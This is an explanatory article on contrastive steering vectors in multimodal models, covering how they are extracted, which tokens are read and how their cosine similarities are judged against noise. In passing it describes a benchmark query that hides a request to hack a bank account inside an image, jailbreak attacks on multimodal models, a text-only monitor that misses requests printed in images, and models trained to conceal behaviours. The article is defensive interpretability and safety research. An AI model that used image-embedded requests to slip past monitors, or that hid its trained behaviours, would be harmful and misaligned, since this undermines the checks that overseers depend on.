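# Contrastive steering vectors in multimodal models and their cosine similarity across inputs and layers

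## What is a steering vector, and where does it act in a multimodal model?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a neural network's internal activations while it runs, to push its output towards some concept or behaviour. They usually compute the vector by recording the model's activations on inputs that show the behaviour and on inputs that do not, then taking the difference. Adding the vector does not change the model's weights, so removing it restores the original behaviour.

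The technique was developed in text-only language models. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used it to increase and decrease seven behaviours, including refusal and hallucination, in Meta's Llama 2 chat models. Multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, usually contain a language model of the same kind, so the same arithmetic applies to them. Part of their input sequence represents an image, so the vector can also act at those positions.

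### From image and question to answer

In one query from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark of unsafe requests that combine an image with text, the image contains a printed phrase about hacking into someone's bank account. The text refers only to a phrase at the bottom of the image and asks for detailed steps. The question is harmless without the image, which contains all the harmful content.

LLaVA-1.5, an open model that several steering studies use, handles such a query with a vision encoder, a connector and a language model (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). The encoder is a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. It divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 squares, each 14 pixels wide, and produces one vector per square. The connector, a small two-layer network, converts each of these vectors into a visual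 token, which is a vector of the length that the language model uses for words (4,096 numbers in the version with 7 billion parameters).

A tokeniser splits the question into words and word fragments, and a lookup table supplies a vector for each. The language model (here Vicuna, which is based on Llama) takes the visual and text tokens as a single sequence and generates the answer one token at a time. Most current large vision-language models follow this three-part design, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on discarding redundant visual tokens.

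*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) trained only the small connector between encoder and language model, in nine combinations of the two, and still obtained reasonable captions. It then compared the activations of visual tokens with stored text activations from about three million captions. Across 15 models, an automated judge found a fitting description among the nearest text activations for 68% of visual tokens, compared with 32% when the same tokens were matched against the model's table of word vectors. Visual tokens in the early layers most resembled text activations from the middle layers, roughly 8 to 16. So visual tokens enter the language model in a form that text reaches only after several layers of processing.

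Inside the language model, every position in the sequence has its own running vector, the residual stream. Write h(0, p) for the vector that enters at position p, whether it stands for a patch of the image or a piece of a word. Layer l computes an update and adds it:

h(l, p) = h(l − 1, p) + F_l(h(l − 1, 1), …, h(l − 1, p))

The activation at layer l and token position p, written h(l, p), is the running vector at that position after l layers have added their outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector, called the residual stream, as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. In the update F_l, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward network works on the vector at p alone. A query with 600 positions in a 32-layer model yields 19,200 activations,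 and a researcher could record or edit any of them.

The effect of an edit depends on its position as well as its layer. Attention takes information only from the same position or earlier ones, so the image positions hold nothing about a question that comes after them, but the last position of the query can draw on both the image and the question. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) looked for the layer where image information crosses into the text positions of LLaVA-Next, a successor to LLaVA-1.5. They set the activations at all image positions to zero, one layer at a time, and scored the coherence of the resulting description. Coherence collapsed when they did this in early layers but barely changed after layer 12, which suggests that editing the image positions at layer 20 would have little effect. But the score didn't measure accuracy, so finer visual detail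 could still cross over later.

### Concepts as directions

Adding one fixed vector can change a concept cleanly only if the model encodes that concept, at least roughly, as a direction in activation space. The idea that models encode concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. An early form of it came from word vectors in 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single offset stood for gender.

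Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three claims that often go under this one name:

- Subspace: the differences between paired examples, such as king and queen, all lie along one line.
- Measurement: a linear probe, meaning a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, can tell which value the concept has.
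- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept in the output and leaves independent concepts alone.

They proved, under stated assumptions, that the three claims fit together. But the proof concerns the last layer of a text model, where activations turn into word probabilities. Steering relies on the intervention claim and usually takes place in the middle layers. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) treat this mismatch as an open problem, since the clearest linear structure keeps appearing before the final layer in experiments.

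The survey also distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, from a weak version, that some features are. The strong version is false. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and place the numbers they use in two-digit addition on a spiral. Counterexamples like these can't refute the weak version, because its defenders can always reply that the hypothesis doesn't cover those features. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for each claim.

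In a small model trained on records of Othello games, the accuracy of linear probes depended heavily on the choice of feature. The probes classified discs as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy reached 99% around the middle of the network when the classes were "mine" and "yours" instead. However, a probe may recover a concept from an activation even if no later layer uses it. To find out whether one does, researchers have to change the activation and watch the output.

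Most of this evidence comes from text-only models, but Rajaram and colleagues ran both kinds of test on images in LLaVA-Next. Linear probes on the average activation over the image positions identified which of 1,000 ImageNet categories a picture belonged to, about as well as classifiers working directly on specialised image encoders. They then made 50 steering vectors from random pairs of categories and added them at the image positions. When steered towards "pizza", the model described a photograph of hay bales on a farm as a picnic. The scene was still outdoors, so the vector had changed the object without removing the setting.

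### The steering operation

The operation itself is one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer and position, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the activation towards the concept, and a negative α pushes it away. The residual stream is a running sum, so the added vector persists through later layers unless one of them cancels it. Attention can also spread its effect to later positions.

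Studies add the vector at different positions. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every position after the user's prompt, while Rajaram and colleagues add it at the image token positions. In both cases, a large enough steering strength α ruins the generated text, whatever the vector's direction.

Given the bank-account image, LLaVA-1.5 without steering lists steps for the break-in. In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) steer the model at layer 15 on each token of the answer. Their vector is the difference between the activations for a reply that treats the activity as harmful and a reply that treats it as acceptable. A small auxiliary network learns to predict this difference for new queries. The steered model replies that the activity is illegal and unsafe and advises against it.

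The method was tested on a held-out fifth of the benchmark's 1,531 queries. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, gives each answer a probability of being unsafe. The unsafe score is the share of answers whose probability is above a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 upwards.

| What is added at layer 15 | Unsafe score | Answer quality (0–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.276 | 6.92 |
| Random vector of matched length | 0.183 | 6.36 |
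| One fixed vector for harmful activities | 0.089 | 6.42 |
| Vector predicted for each query | 0.082 | 6.56 |

The random vector lowers the unsafe score by about a third just by disturbing the model, so the drop from 0.276 to 0.082 overstates the direction's own effect. The rest of the drop is still large, and the meaningful vectors damage the answers slightly less than the random one does.

### Models that also generate images

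LLaVA-1.5 takes images as input but produces only text, so steering can change only what it writes about an image. Unified multimodal models generate both text and images. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied three of these models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which have between 7 and 34 billion parameters. In each, one set of weights predicts the next token, which may be a piece of text or a code for a piece of an image, and h′ = h + αv applies to both kinds of token without modification. When the team took a vector from pairs of formal and colloquial sentences and added it while UniAR was generating images, the people in the images wore more formal clothes.

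Models called "unified" differ in their weights and image codes. Some, such as BAGEL, use separate weights to generate text and images, so there is less reason to expect one vector to work for both. UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid use shared weights, but UniAR gets its image codes from an encoder that already matches images to language, while Emu3.5 and Liquid use codes designed to reconstruct pixels. Findings about unified models are therefore weak evidence about LLaVA, which takes images as input but does not generate them, and vice versa.

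### Comparing steering vectors

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical directions, and is 0 for perpendicular ones. It ignores length, which suits steering vectors because α sets their length separately.

Park and colleagues showed that training does not guarantee that the ordinary cosine tracks meaning. At its last layer, a text model computes word probabilities from the dot product of the activation with a vector for each word. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every activation by the inverse transpose of A, these dot products stay the same, and so does the model's behaviour. But the cosines between directions generally change, unless A only rotates or rescales. Park and colleagues propose a different inner product, which weights the dot product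 by the inverse covariance of the word vectors so that independent concepts, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. Parekh and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both use the ordinary cosine, so their figures are safer as comparisons within one model than as absolute measures of shared meaning.

Four comparisons matter to someone who wants to control or inspect a multimodal model.

A single averaged vector can serve all inputs if different queries give the same vector for a behaviour, but otherwise it may suit none of them. On POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that are absent from an image, Parekh and colleagues found that an averaged vector made LLaVA-1.5 slightly less accurate, while vectors computed separately for each input made it more accurate.

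A high cosine similarity between the vectors for two behaviours suggests that steering one will also steer the other. A developer may want a model to refuse to help with a crime but to answer a question about savings and suggest a financial adviser. The fixed vector for harmful activities often made LLaVA-1.5 treat benign financial questions as dangerous. If the two vectors were perpendicular, the developer might be able to adjust the behaviours separately.

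One reason to compare steering vectors from text and images is practical. Pairs of sentences that differ in one respect are easy to write, but Zeng and colleagues note that matching pairs of images are much harder to make. If both give the same vector, a developer can build a safeguard from text and apply it to images, but if the vectors differ, a monitor that uses only the text direction could miss a request printed in an image.

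The cosine similarity between vectors from different layers indicates how well a vector extracted at one layer will work at another. If neighbouring layers give nearly the same vector, the exact choice of layer should matter little, but if layers 5 and 15 give different vectors, the one from layer 15 may have a different effect at layer 5, or none. The depth at which the vector's direction stops changing is a rough guide to where the model's representation of the concept settles.

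## How is a steering vector extracted from contrasting inputs?

Researchers compute most steering vectors as a difference in means. They take the average activation on examples that show a concept or behaviour and subtract the average on examples that do not. The result depends mostly on which inputs they contrast and which token's activation they read.

### The difference in means

The procedure is the same for text-only and multimodal models:

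1. Collect N contrastive pairs. In each pair, input x⁺ shows the behaviour and input x⁻ does not.
2. Choose a token position, such as the last token of the input.
3. Run the model on every input and store the activation at that position after each layer. One run supplies all the layers.
4. At each layer, average the activations for the positive inputs and, separately, for the negative inputs.
5. Subtract the negative average from the positive one.
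6. Divide the result by its length if only the direction matters.

With h_l(x) for the stored activation of input x at layer l, steps 4 and 5 amount to:

v_l = (1/N) Σ [h_l(x⁺) − h_l(x⁻)]

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, and the differences within two pairs are (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0). Their average is (3, 0, 0), and dividing it by its length of 3 gives (1, 0, 0). The first number stays in the average because it rises by 3 in both pairs, while the second averages to 0 because it rises by 1 in one pair and falls by 1 in the other.

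Averaging removes only what varies from pair to pair. If the positive inputs were also longer than the negative ones, and length raised the third number by 2, the differences would be (3, 1, 2) and (3, −1, 2), and the vector would be their average, (3, 0, 2). More pairs of the same kind would not remove the unwanted 2.

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so changing which positive is paired with which negative doesn't change the vector. Writing inputs in pairs still helps keep the two sets alike, and the pair differences show how consistent the direction is. In the example, each difference has a cosine of 0.95 with the average. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) compared 36 behaviours in the text-only Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose pair differences pointed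 in more similar directions.

After step 6, only the steering strength α controls how far the vector moves an activation. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi et al., 2026) treats the vectors with and without this step as two separate methods. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) instead sets the vector's length so that α = 1 moves an activation by the gap between the two class averages.

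### What else the contrast contains

Contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses pairs of inputs that differ by a single token. Both inputs contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter A and the other with B. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and the options are yes and no. The researchers read the activation at the letter and averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise, whereas an earlier method had used just one pair. Extracting a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU, because the method only runs the model forwards and trains nothing.

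The difference also includes the answer letter. In Llama 2, the activations always separated by letter, but by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. If A is the positive answer in half of the pairs and B in the other half, the letter cancels out. If A is usually the positive answer, the vector will partly push the model towards answering "A". Balancing the letters does not remove other differences between the answers. In the slang question, the answer that accepts correction also begins with "Yes", so a dataset full of such questions could produce a vector for agreeing in general.

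To extract a refusal direction, researchers can contrast requests that the model refuses with requests that it answers, without supplying any answers. They read the activation at the end of each request, before the reply begins, so it reflects how the model itself processes the request. But the two sets may differ in more than refusal. A request for bomb-making instructions, for example, also differs from a request for a bread recipe in subject, vocabulary and danger. The difference between the two sets' mean activations may therefore represent harmful subject matter as much as refusal.

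*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) shows how large this problem can be. It compared maths problems with factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small text-only model. In the original data, prompt length alone separated the two sets with a score of 0.994, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Matching the sets for length lowered that score to 0.66, but a classifier that saw only the vocabulary still scored 0.991. The difference in means scored 1.00, but because vocabulary alone scored almost as high, this is weak evidence that it represents reasoning rather than the words that maths problems use.

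Parekh and colleagues keep the whole query fixed and change only the text that follows it. Their recipe, prompt-to-steer (2025), takes an image I and a question T and appends either a desired completion T⁺ or an undesired one T⁻:

X⁺ = (I, T ‖ T⁺),  X⁻ = (I, T ‖ T⁻)

z = h(L, q⁺)(X⁺) − h(L, q⁻)(X⁻)

Here ‖ means "followed by", L is the chosen layer, and q⁺ and q⁻ are the positions of the last token in each completion. The researchers supply the completions instead of having the model write them, which is called teacher forcing. Each query gives its own vector z, and averaging these vectors over queries gives a fixed vector.

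The completions come after the image, so the activations at the image positions are identical in the two runs. The difference comes entirely from the completions, including their wording, length and kind of caution. The team used the harmful-or-acceptable completions only for nine categories of harmful request. For legal, financial and health questions, they contrasted leaving the matter to a human expert with leaving it to an AI. A fixed vector from the harmful-or-acceptable completions alone hardly changed how often LLaVA-1.5 recommended an expert on those questions (27.6% of answers, compared with 25.0% without steering). Averaging over both kinds of completion raised the figure to 32.9% but made the vector less effective at reducing unsafe answers. No particular pair of completions is guaranteed to be the best.

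A supplied completion may be something the model would never write. Herbster and colleagues avoid this by having text-only models write their own answers under two system prompts, identical except for a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The resulting vector could represent the instruction to deceive as well as deception itself. However, it helped an investigating agent uncover behaviours that other researchers had trained models to have and to hide. Those models were given no instruction to deceive, so the vector represents more than the presence of that instruction.

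The format of the examples also affects the vector's direction. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven prompt types and found that they pointed in distinct directions yet steered about equally well. So a modest cosine similarity between two vectors for the same behaviour does not show that either fails.

### Which token to read

Activations are usually taken from the last token of a query, since it can draw on both the image and the question. A chat model's prompt ends with several formatting tokens, so "the last token" is ambiguous. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested four of these tokens in the text-only Llama-3.1-8B. Their positive prompts began with a prefix, such as an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage, and their negative prompts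 had no prefix. They kept the data and the estimator fixed and counted how many of 512 concepts they could steer with each token.

| Token read | Fears steered | Moods steered | Average over five kinds of concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the reply's header | 74.5% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Marker that closes the header | 10.3% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
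| Newline | 12.1% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen separately at each layer | 72.7% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

The last row uses whichever of the four tokens attends most to the prefix at that layer. Other estimators, including the difference in means, showed a similar pattern. A researcher who read only the newline token would have wrongly concluded that most fears have no usable direction, because one can be found three tokens earlier.

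Averaging over many tokens suits a property that is present throughout a text, such as its language. Every word in a French sentence is evidence of French, but the last token may be a full stop. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that averaging over all tokens worked better than using the last token for language vectors.

In a multimodal model, researchers can also average the activations over the visual tokens. When the image comes before the question, this average contains no information about the question. Small objects also contribute little to it. An object that covers 20 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens contributes about 3.5% of the average.

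*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids both limits by putting the prompt before the image and reading only one object's tokens. The researchers run the same image twice with prompts that refer to different objects. They then take the object's activations from the run whose prompt refers to it and subtract its activations from the other run. The object looks the same in both runs, so the difference mainly reflects its role in the question.

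Both sides of the contrast can also come from a single answer. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) measures how much the probability of each answer token changes when the image is missing. It then subtracts the average activation of the least affected tokens from that of the most affected, and combines the differences from many samples. The method needs no example of a bad answer, but it has to process each answer twice, once with the image and once without. Words for objects and colours probably depend on the image more than words like "the" do, so the vector may partly reflect the type of word.

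### Other estimators

Researchers can also find a direction in the stored activations without subtraction, most commonly with logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe. Logistic regression learns a weight for each number in the activation, plus a threshold, and the list of weights becomes the steering vector.

The difference in means uses only the two averages, while logistic regression also responds to the spread around them. Suppose the averages differ by (3, 3, 0), and within each class the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9, so the second predicts the class less reliably. If the numbers vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the best classifier weights each number by its difference in means divided by its variance, which gives (3, 1/3, 0). The cosine similarity between this vector and the difference in means is 0.78.

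Herbster and colleagues compared the two estimators at every layer of two text-only models and averaged the cosines over layers:

| Behaviour | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Honesty | 0.94 | 0.80 |

A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, and 0.80 to about 37 degrees. The authors attribute the lower figure to greater overlap between honest and dishonest activations in Qwen. When the classes overlap, the classifier's direction shifts away from the line between the averages, which reduces errors. They suggest that logistic regression may be preferable in such cases, but this does not follow for steering, because a direction that separates the classes better need not change the output more. In the example, adding (3, 3, 0) moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one, and no multiple of (3, 1/3,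 0) does. A clearer advantage of logistic regression is its threshold, which the authors use to avoid steering tokens that already lie on the honest side.

Classification accuracy is a poor way to choose between the estimators. In Nabi's experiment, the difference in means and the logistic-regression direction both separated the two sets almost perfectly at their best layers.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The framework *EasySteer* (2025) can apply PCA either to the pair differences or to the members of each pair after subtracting the pair's midpoint. Standard PCA first subtracts the average of its inputs, which can remove the direction we want. With the pair differences (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0), it would subtract (3, 0, 0) and return (0, 1, 0). The midpoint version returns (1, 0, 0), because its inputs already average to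 zero. PCA also does not determine the sign of its answer, so a vector meant to increase a behaviour might reduce it. *EasySteer* therefore checks which class projects further along the vector and flips the vector if necessary.

Davarmanesh and colleagues used a Recursive Feature Machine to obtain the figures in their token comparison. This method fits a nonlinear predictor of the class and takes the direction to which the predictor's output is most sensitive, averaged over examples. It can use patterns that a linear classifier misses, but it requires more computation and has more settings to choose.

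### Choosing tokens by their gradients

Most of the hundreds of visual tokens in a query may have little to do with the behaviour. GrAInS, a method from Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, finds the influential ones before it builds a vector. It starts with a preferred and a rejected answer to each query and computes how strongly the model favours the preferred one:

f(x) = log P(preferred answer | x) − log P(rejected answer | x)

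It then uses integrated gradients to assign each input token a share of f. The method gradually changes the input from a blank version to the real one and adds up the gradient of f along the way. The gradient at the real input alone can be close to zero when the model is already confident, even for a decisive token.

In vision-language models, GrAInS picks the 20 image or text tokens that most favour the preferred answer and the 20 that most favour the rejected one. It blanks out each group in turn and records how the activation at the last token shifts. PCA over 50 samples reduces the shifts to one direction per group, and the steering vector is the direction for the preferred-answer tokens minus the direction for the rejected-answer tokens.

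On SPA-VL, a safety dataset with a preferred and a rejected answer to each image question, unsteered LLaVA-1.6-7B gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 40.2% of cases. Contrastive activation addition raised this to 43.7% and GrAInS to 48.4%. GrAInS reached 44.3% when it selected only text tokens and 46.5% when it selected only visual tokens, so both kinds contributed.

GrAInS also steers every layer and restores each activation to its original length, so its lead over contrastive activation addition can't be attributed to token selection alone. A fairer comparison is with the same method using randomly chosen tokens. In the text-only Llama-3.1-8B, most of the gain came from choosing the right tokens: average accuracy on three tests was 50.1% without steering, 52.8% with random tokens and 59.8% with tokens chosen by integrated gradients.

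This method requires a set of answer pairs and a backward pass through the model at each of five or ten points between the blank input and the real one. Extraction took about 302 seconds on one GPU for 50 SPA-VL samples.

### Concept dictionaries

*Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, DACO, that builds about 15,000 vectors for each layer studied, using a separate contrast for each concept. DACO takes its concepts from WordNet, a lexical database, and searches a collection of captioned images for examples. The image-text model CLIP scores how well each picture and each caption match the concept, and a combined score favours examples where both do. The best matches become the positive examples, and an equal number of poor matches become the negative ones. Each concept vector is the difference between the two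 groups' mean activations at the last token.

Inputs that match a concept poorly are easy to find automatically, but using them as controls doesn't isolate the concept well. A photograph of a taco differs from one of an office building in almost every way, so the vector for "taco" probably also represents "food" to a large extent. Consistent with this, the dictionary's vectors for "taco", "omelet" and "iced coffee" lie close together. This may be acceptable for safety, where the aim is to suppress a whole region of harmful concepts, but it would be a weakness when separating two neighbouring concepts.

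The main difficulty with so many vectors is deciding how much of each to add or remove. One option is sparse coding, which expresses the current activation as a combination of a few dictionary vectors and subtracts the undesirable ones. DACO's preferred option is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns its own set of directions for reconstructing activations. The dictionary provides the starting values for these directions and, after training, the labels that mark them as desirable or undesirable.

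The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The safety score averages a classifier's verdicts on replies to JailBreakV-28K, a set of attacks on multimodal models. MMMU tests general knowledge and reasoning with images.

| Method | Extra time per token | Safety score | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | none | 0.543 | 54.6% |
| Adding and subtracting concept vectors | 10.8% | 0.675 | 44.1% |
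| Sparse coding with the dictionary | 49.4% | 0.752 | 49.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder with the dictionary | 14.6% | 0.841 | 52.1% |

The autoencoder gives the best safety score and loses the least accuracy. Initializing it from the dictionary accounts for only a small part of this, since an autoencoder of the same type without that initialization scored 0.822 for safety and 50.5% on MMMU. The extra time per token excludes preparation, which involves running the model on more than 400,000 image-caption pairs, having a stronger model rate the concepts, and training an autoencoder for each layer.

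In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) build a dictionary of concepts without naming them in advance. They group LLaVA's activations into clusters, treat the centre of each cluster as a concept, and subtract one centre from another to get a steering vector. This requires no contrastive pairs, but someone has to interpret each cluster afterwards from the images that activate it most and the words closest to it. Many of these vectors are not useful for steering, so the team looks for those that most reliably push the model towards a particular answer.

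## How is similarity between steering vectors measured, and what value counts as high?

Whether a cosine similarity between two steering vectors counts as high depends on the number of dimensions, the noise in each vector and whether the two vectors come from the same inputs. In a model with thousands of dimensions, a cosine of 0.2 is far above chance, but a cosine of 0.96 can still be evidence that a direction has changed.

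### The formula and the random baseline

For two vectors u and v, each with d numbers:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The pair differences (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0) have a dot product of 9 − 1 = 8, and each has length √10, so their cosine is 8/(√10 × √10) = 0.8.

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. Suppose two vectors, u and v, each have length 1, and the axes are rotated so that u points along the first axis. The cosine is then the first number in v. The squares of all d numbers in v add up to 1, and in a random direction they all have the same average, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. This standard deviation is the random baseline, and it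 is 0.016 for d = 4,096, the width of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

A cosine of 0.2 is about 13 times that baseline, so chance is not a plausible explanation for it. But a unit vector v with a cosine of 0.2 to u breaks down as follows:

v = 0.2u + 0.98w

Here w is a unit vector perpendicular to u. Adding v to an activation moves it almost five times as far along w as along u, so u and v overlap somewhat but point in mostly different directions.

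| Cosine | Angle | Share of squared length in common | Multiple of the random baseline (d = 4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87° | 0.25% | 3 |
| 0.2 | 78° | 4% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 25% | 32 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 49% | 45 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 81% | 58 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 98% | 63 |

In the random baseline, every direction is equally likely, but activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested the effect of this on a vector against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the text-only Qwen3-14B. The vector's cosines with 320 completely random directions had a standard deviation of 0.014, as the formula predicts. When 320 random directions were drawn instead from the eight dimensions in which the activations varied most, the standard deviation was 0.34, close to 1/√8, and 8% of the cosines were above 0.5. So a cosine of 0.3 between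 two steering vectors may mean only that both lie in the few dimensions where activations vary most.

A cosine well above chance does not guarantee that steering works. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors for the same purpose from different datasets. In Qwen-3.5 9B, a multimodal model tested on text questions, the vectors' cosines were between 0.30 and 0.64, but steering had no effect on behaviour.

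Conversely, a small cosine can matter. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, compared each concept's difference in means with the direction that most raises the probability of the concept's name. In a text-only model with 32 billion parameters, the cosine averaged 0.09 for emotions and about 0.01 for most mathematical concepts. Steering with an emotion's vector typically put its name among the 40 tokens whose probability rose most. For most mathematical concepts, the name ranked 16,000th or lower. Adding a vector at strength α moves the activation along another direction by α times their cosine, so the activation moves nine times as far with a cosine of 0.09 as with 0.01.

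### How noise lowers a cosine

A steering vector is estimated from a limited number of pairs, so two vectors for the same concept rarely have a cosine of 1. Suppose each pair difference is the sum of a true difference s, of length 1, and noise of length 10 that points in an unrelated direction for every pair. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, a random error of only about 0.16 in each number produces noise of that length.

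Averaging n pairs leaves s unchanged, but the errors partly cancel, and the squared length of the noise falls from 100 to 100/n. With 100 pairs, it is 1. Now estimate the vector twice, from two separate sets of 100 pairs:

a = s + e_a,  b = s + e_b

1. The dot product a · b contains s · s = 1 and three terms that involve noise. Those three average to zero, so the expected dot product is 1.
2. The squared length of each estimate is about 1 + 1 = 2, from the true difference and the remaining noise.
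3. The expected cosine is therefore about 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5.

With 400 pairs in each set, the remaining noise has a squared length of 0.25, and the expected cosine is 1/1.25 = 0.8. In general, if σ is the length of the noise in one pair:

expected cosine ≈ ‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + σ²/n)

The expected cosine between an estimate and the true direction is the square root of this.

| Pairs in each estimate | Length of remaining noise | Cosine between two estimates | Cosine with the true direction |
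|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 900 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2,500 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Noise also makes a vector longer. With 100 pairs, the estimated difference has a length of about 1.41, although the true length is 1. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) simulated this effect with 2,048 dimensions and 256 examples per class. The uncorrected estimate was 4.03 when the true distance between the classes was 0.5, and 5.00 when it was 3.0. Subtracting the expected noise from the squared length brought the estimates to 0.44 and 2.99. So a long steering vector is not by itself a sign that the model represents a concept strongly.

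Nobody can observe the true direction, but researchers can measure the noise with a split-half cosine. They divide the pairs at random into two halves, compute a vector from each and take the cosine between them. Repeating this with many random splits and averaging gives a steadier figure. The result describes vectors from half of the data, and the full set is less noisy. If the split-half cosine is r, two vectors that each used as many pairs as the full set would have an expected cosine of

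2r / (1 + r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies to correlations. It converts a split-half cosine of 0.5 to 0.67, which matches the noise formula when the number of pairs doubles from 100 to 200.

Some steering vectors have very little noise. Varshney computed refusal directions in the text-only Qwen2.5-1.5B from 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests. At six layers, the split-half cosines ranged from 0.979 to 0.994. A version of the noise formula for two unpaired classes predicted them to within 0.001:

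expected split-half cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4d/(nρ²))

Here n is the number of requests per class, and ρ is the distance between the class averages divided by the standard deviation of a single number in the activation. At layer 16, ρ was 61, much larger than people tend to assume. Harmful and harmless requests differ in many ways, which probably helps make this direction so stable.

For other behaviours the noise is larger. Braun computed vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat from subsets of a 500-pair set and compared them with the vector from all 500 pairs. With 100 pairs, the cosine was above 0.9 for most behaviours. But the reference vector included those same 100 pairs, which inflates the cosine. Even if the pair differences were pure noise, the cosine would be about √(100/500) ≈ 0.45. Under the noise model above, a cosine of 0.9 in this test corresponds to only about 0.76 between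 vectors from two separate sets of 100 pairs.

A high split-half cosine shows that an average is stable, but the model may still not represent the concept along a straight line. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied true and false statements in the text-only Llama-3.1-8B. When the model hallucinated, its activations formed curves in the later layers, at least in the dimensions they plotted. No single direction describes a curve well, so a cosine between two such directions means less.

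### Comparing two noisy vectors

Noise lowers the cosine between two different concepts in the same way. Suppose their true directions have a cosine of 0.6, and each vector has a reliability of 0.5, meaning that two independent estimates of it would have an expected cosine of 0.5. If both true differences have a length of 1, the expected dot product is 0.6. But each estimate has a length of √2, so the observed cosine is about 0.6/2 = 0.3. With reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the general formula is:

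observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁ × r₂)

In this example, even two vectors for the same concept would have a cosine of only 0.5, so 0.5 is a fairer standard than 1. Dividing the observed 0.3 by 0.5 recovers the true cosine of 0.6. This correction is risky when the reliabilities are low. If both could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2, an observed cosine of 0.06 could correspond to a true cosine anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. Collecting more pairs is safer than relying on a large correction.

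Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a split-half standard of this kind in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They told four text-only models how costly a missed diabetes diagnosis was compared with a false alarm. One vector came from raising the cost of a missed diagnosis from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, and the other came from making the same change with the two errors swapped. The cosine between the vectors should approach 1 if a model represented only the size of the number, whereas the vectors should point in opposite directions if it represented which error was worse. Since noise alone keeps the cosine below 1, the team compared it with the cosine between vectors computed from two halves of the patients within each condition.

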